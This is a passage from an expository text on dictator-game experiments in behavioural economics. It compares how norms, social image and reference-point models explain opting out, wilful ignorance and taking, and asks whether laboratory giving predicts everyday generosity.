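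In a follow-up study, Dana and colleagues compared this game with a private version, in which the recipient got any gift as part of the payment for a separate task, without learning where it came from. Only one dictator left the private game. The choice to leave therefore depended on whether the recipient would know about the game, which rules out several other reasons for leaving, such as wanting to escape responsibility or thinking that the experimenter expected it.

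Dana and colleagues compare this to crossing the street to avoid a beggar. They also describe a 1973 study by Samuel Gaertner in which a Black caller pretended to have used his last dime on a wrong number and asked whoever answered to call a tow truck for him. White liberals were more likely than white conservatives to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could.

Edward Lazear, Ulrike Malmendier and Roberto Weber (2012) studied what happens when dictators can choose in advance to opt out of the game. Breitmoser and Vorjohann (2018), in *Welfare-Based Altruism*, report that around half of dictators opt out when they can, including many who would otherwise have given a lot. When Lazear and colleagues made opting out less attractive, the people who gave nothing returned to the game first, followed by the least generous givers and then by more generous ones.

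Suppose that a dictator who stays out of the game gets a fixed payment. Someone who would keep all $10 returns as soon as that payment drops below $10. Someone who would reluctantly give $2 keeps $8, so she returns only when it drops below $8, and someone who would reluctantly give $5 returns only when it drops below $5. An experimenter or fundraiser who pays people to take part therefore attracts the least generous first. Households had much the same choice when DellaVigna and colleagues announced charity visits by flyer and let them opt out.

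The two experiments had different results on who leaves. In the first study by Dana and colleagues, leaving was almost unrelated to the size of the planned gift, but only eleven people left, so the study could easily have missed a relationship. Daylian Cain and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about half of all sharing in such games is reluctant.

### Choosing not to know

A dictator can also avoid finding out what her choice does to the other person. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007), the dictator chose between A and B, and a coin toss had decided which of two sets of payoffs applied:

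| | Conflicting interests (dictator / recipient) | Shared interests (dictator / recipient) |
|---|---|---|
| A | $6 / $1 | $6 / $5 |
| B | $5 / $5 | $5 / $1 |

When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, 74 percent gave up $1 so that the recipient got $4 more. Other dictators saw only their own payoffs but could click a button to reveal the recipient's for free. About half did not click. Among everyone in this second group whose interests conflicted with the recipient's, only 37 percent gave up the $1.

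With a fixed altruism weight α, a dictator who knows about the conflict prefers B if

5 + 5α > 6 + α, that is, α > 1/4.

If she doesn't click, the recipient can expect an average of $3 from either option, so she should choose A, and her expected utility is 6 + 3α. If she clicks, she can choose B when their interests conflict and A when they don't, for an average of 5.5 + 5α. Clicking is better if

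5.5 + 5α > 6 + 3α, that is, α > 1/4.

The two thresholds are the same, so everyone who would share when told about the conflict should also want to know about it. About three-quarters of dictators shared when told, but far fewer clicked to find out.

Dictators can have more innocent reasons for not clicking. Clicking takes a little effort and delays the payment, and people often feel less responsible for what they fail to do than for what they do. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the original study, Larson and Capra (2009) addressed these reasons with a double-blind experiment. They gave dictators two folders that took the same effort to open, only one of which revealed the recipient's payoffs. The share choosing B fell from 78 percent to 22 percent, and 53 percent of those who could choose ignorance did so.

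That experiment was very small. The percentages fit seven of nine dictators in one group and two of nine in the other. The reported p-value of 0.028 matches a one-tailed test on those counts, and a two-tailed test would give about 0.057. Still, the result agrees closely with the original, and a later, simpler version found an effect of similar size.

In the original study, three-quarters of the dictators who looked and found a conflict chose B. In Larson and Capra's version, most of those who found one chose A anyway. Larson and Capra suggest that these dictators felt less guilty because the recipient couldn't tell whether they had looked.

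### Norms

Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber (2013) proposed that people care about their own money and about whether others would consider an action appropriate:

U = S + φ × N(a),

where S is the dictator's payoff, N(a) is how socially appropriate people think action a is, and φ is how much she cares about that. The recipient's payoff does not appear, though it may affect what people find appropriate. To measure N without studying the dictators themselves, Krupka and Weber had other people rate each action and paid them for giving the same rating as most of the group. This rewards a person for reporting the shared view instead of her own.

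Some invented ratings show how a norm can produce List's result. Suppose that φ = 2 and ratings run from −1 to 1:

| Action | Payoff | Rating if she can only give | Utility | Rating if she can also take | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives $1 | $9 | 0.1 | 9.2 | 0.4 | 9.8 |
| Gives nothing | $10 | −0.5 | 9.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Takes $1 | $11 | | | −0.9 | 9.2 |

A fixed concern for others can't explain why a dictator gives $1 when she can only give but nothing when she can also take, although she never takes anything. Norms also explain taking games easily, because Krupka and Weber's raters considered taking less acceptable than not giving, even where the payoffs were the same.

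The private game is harder for this model to explain, because if keeping all the money is inappropriate, it should be just as inappropriate when the recipient will never know. The model can allow a different rating for each situation, but then it needs new ratings for every new experiment. Those ratings test the model only if researchers collect them before seeing what dictators do, rather than inferring them from the choices.

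### Social image

James Andreoni and Douglas Bernheim (2009) assumed that people differ in how much they care about fairness and like others to think that they care. In a simplified form, for a dictator who gives x out of $10,

U = S + μ × I(x) − f × (x − 5)²,

where I(x) is how fair the audience thinks she is after seeing the gift, μ is how much she cares about that opinion, and f is how much she really minds an uneven split. The audience cannot see the true f and has to judge by x.

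A concern for appearing fair can explain why so many dictators give exactly half, which many models fail to predict. Suppose the fairest people give half of $10. Someone slightly less fair who gives $4.90 saves 10 cents, but the audience then knows that she isn't one of the fairest. Many people who care about fairness to different degrees therefore give exactly half. Andreoni and Bernheim tested this by letting chance sometimes replace the dictator's decision with a small fixed amount, without telling the recipient which had happened. As chance intervened more often, more dictators chose exactly that amount, since the recipient might blame chance.

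Concern for how others see them explains why dictators pay to leave the game when the recipient would otherwise learn about it, and stay when the recipient would not. It also explains why dictators who had looked at the recipient's payoffs could still choose A in Larson and Capra's experiment. It doesn't explain why other dictators refuse to look, because the recipient cannot see whether they looked. Explaining that requires including the dictator's image in her own eyes, since she may want to go on thinking that she is fair. Concern for how others see them also cannot explain why about a third of Koch and Normann's dictators gave to people who did not know that anyone had made a decision.

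### Reference points

Breitmoser and Vorjohann keep the idea that people care about others but change what they care about. In their model, a dictator cares about the recipient's welfare, which depends on how the recipient's payoff compares with a reference point, such as the amount the recipient expected:

U = v(S − r₁) + α × v(R − r₂).

Here R is the recipient's payoff, r₁ and r₂ are the two people's reference points, and v is the value function from prospect theory, a theory of how people choose under risk. Each extra dollar above the reference point adds less value than the one before, and falling below the reference point lowers value more than rising above it by the same amount increases it.

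For example, let v be the square root of a gain and minus twice the square root of a loss, with α = 0.5 and r₁ = 0. The dictator has $10 and can give only whole dollars.

| Situation | What the recipient expects | Her best choice | Her utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | $4 | Gives $5 | 2.74 |
| Leaves with $9 | $0 | | 3.00 |
| Private game | $0 | Gives $2 | 3.54 |

Her altruism weight is 0.5 in both games. She would take $9 to leave the ordinary game, because entering it creates an expectation that is expensive to meet. She would not leave the private game, where giving $2 pleases a recipient who expects nothing.

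The model also allows a dictator to switch from giving to taking once taking is an option. Because v bends at the reference point, she may prefer a generous outcome to a neutral one and an outright selfish one to both. But if the reference points stay fixed, so does her ranking of outcomes, and adding the option to take cannot move her from giving $1 to giving nothing. The model can explain that switch only if the option to take also lowers what the recipient expects.

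Abraham and Krčál found that dictators think recipients expect less when the dictator can take money as well as give it. On average, dictators thought the recipient expected a gift of about €1 when they could only give, and a loss of about 70 cents when they could also take. The experimenters asked about these beliefs after the dictators had decided, so some dictators may have adjusted their beliefs to justify their choices.

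Breitmoser and Vorjohann fitted their model to about 6,500 decisions by 981 people in nine experiments covering 83 treatments. They used estimates from one set of treatments to predict behaviour in others, and the model predicted better than CES altruism in every combination. Adding a warm glow from giving and a discomfort from taking to the CES function did not reliably improve its predictions, nor did adding envy and guilt. The distribution of reference points was similar across the experiments, with clusters that resembled people who don't give, altruistic givers, and people who give under social pressure.

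This is better evidence than a good fit to the original data, because a flexible model that only describes old results usually predicts new ones badly. The evidence covers standard games, games where the recipient starts with money, and games that allow taking or opting out, but not wilful ignorance. The model has no obvious explanation for wilful ignorance, because a dictator who cares about the recipient's welfare should still want to know how her choice affects it.

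| Finding | Norms | Social image | Reference points |
|---|---|---|---|
| An option to take lowers giving | Yes, giving nothing becomes more acceptable | Yes, giving nothing no longer looks the worst | Yes, if recipients also expect less |
| Recipients keep more in taking games | Yes | Only if people judge taking more harshly | Yes, recipients start with more to lose |
| Dictators pay to leave, but not when the game is private | Only if the norm depends on what the recipient knows | Yes | Yes |
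| Dictators avoid free information | Only if the norm excuses ignorance | Only if they want to impress themselves | No |
| Dictators give to recipients who know nothing | Yes | Only if they want to impress themselves | Yes |

Norms and reference points may partly describe the same thing. Breitmoser and Vorjohann used their estimates to predict the appropriateness ratings Krupka and Weber collected, and found that people rate an action as more appropriate when it leaves the worse-off player with more welfare.

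### From the laboratory to everyday giving

If the available choices can change giving this much, laboratory gifts may be a poor guide to what people do elsewhere. In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, Levitt and List (2007) treat a decision as a trade-off between money and a moral cost or benefit. The moral cost or benefit depends on the situation, so an amount measured in one situation may not apply in another.

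Of the lab findings, levels of giving carry over worst to ordinary life. List points out that scores of students have sent cash to anonymous strangers in experiments, yet people rarely do this outside them. The version of his experiment in which both players had earned their money is probably the closest to ordinary life, where most money has an owner who worked for it. In that version, two-thirds of dictators neither gave nor took, 28 percent took something and 6 percent gave. This looks much more like how strangers treat each other than the results of the version in which dictators could only give, where 71 percent gave.

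The Las Vegas test with casino chips points to the same conclusion. A comment on *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* suggests a fairer design that would give the bystander a better claim to the chips. The subject and the bystander would both ask for them, and the traveller would hand them all to the subject.

Studies differ on whether people who give more in experiments also give more elsewhere. Matthias Benz and Stephan Meier (2008) compared students' donations in an experiment with donations the same students had made to funds at the University of Zurich. Students gave more in the experiment, but those who gave more in one setting also tended to give more in the other. Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez later compared several games with a range of helpful behaviour outside the laboratory and found that the games predicted it poorly. The difference makes some sense, since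 donating in an experiment resembles donating to a university fund much more than a dictator game resembles helping a stranger in person.

Abraham and Krčál tried to make the game more lifelike by letting the recipient first decide whether to enter, much as a person in need decides whether to ask for help. In this version, the option to take reduced the share of givers only from 50 to 43 percent, compared with a drop from 64 to 42 percent when a random device decided who entered. They conclude that their version may measure altruism more reliably.

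The experiment can't show that letting recipients choose makes giving more stable. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant, the average transfer fell by more in the new version (about €2) than in the old one (about €1.50), and each group had fewer than 40 dictators.

### Altruism as one motive among several

None of this requires people to be indifferent to others. Dana and colleagues do not deny that people have real concern for others' welfare; they argue only that gifts may overstate it. By a rough estimate, about 27 of their 40 dictators had planned to give something, and about 18 of those turned down the chance to leave. In Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment, dictators still chose the fair option half as often when they had an excuse not to know how their choice affected the other person.

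A defender of altruism can therefore write a dictator's utility as

U = S + αR + (norms, image and other people's expectations),

where α stays the same and everything in brackets changes with the situation. An option to take changes the norm and a quiet exit removes the audience, but neither changes how much the dictator cares about the recipient. On this view the CES functions that fitted Andreoni and Miller's students so well were measuring α plus whatever the instructions added, and the total was stable because the instructions stayed the same throughout the session.

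The hardest result for this defence is that only 10 percent of dictators gave anything when they could take up to $5 from the recipient. But giving is the wrong measure there, because a dictator who leaves the recipient's $5 alone has passed up $5. List found that people still avoided the most selfish choice whatever the options were, and the average dictator in that group passed up $2.52. Some of that may be altruism and some may be reluctance to take, and the experiment cannot separate the two.

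The other objection is that a formula with enough extra terms can fit anything. The defence is only as strong as the model's ability to predict choices in one situation from α, the concern for the recipient, measured in another. Breitmoser and Vorjohann's predictions across experiments are the best evidence that this is possible. Their model succeeds by letting the recipient's expectations vary while α stays fixed. A stricter test would measure each person's α in a private game, where neither image nor expectations should matter, and then predict what the same person does when the recipient is told about the game, when taking is possible, and when that person can leave.
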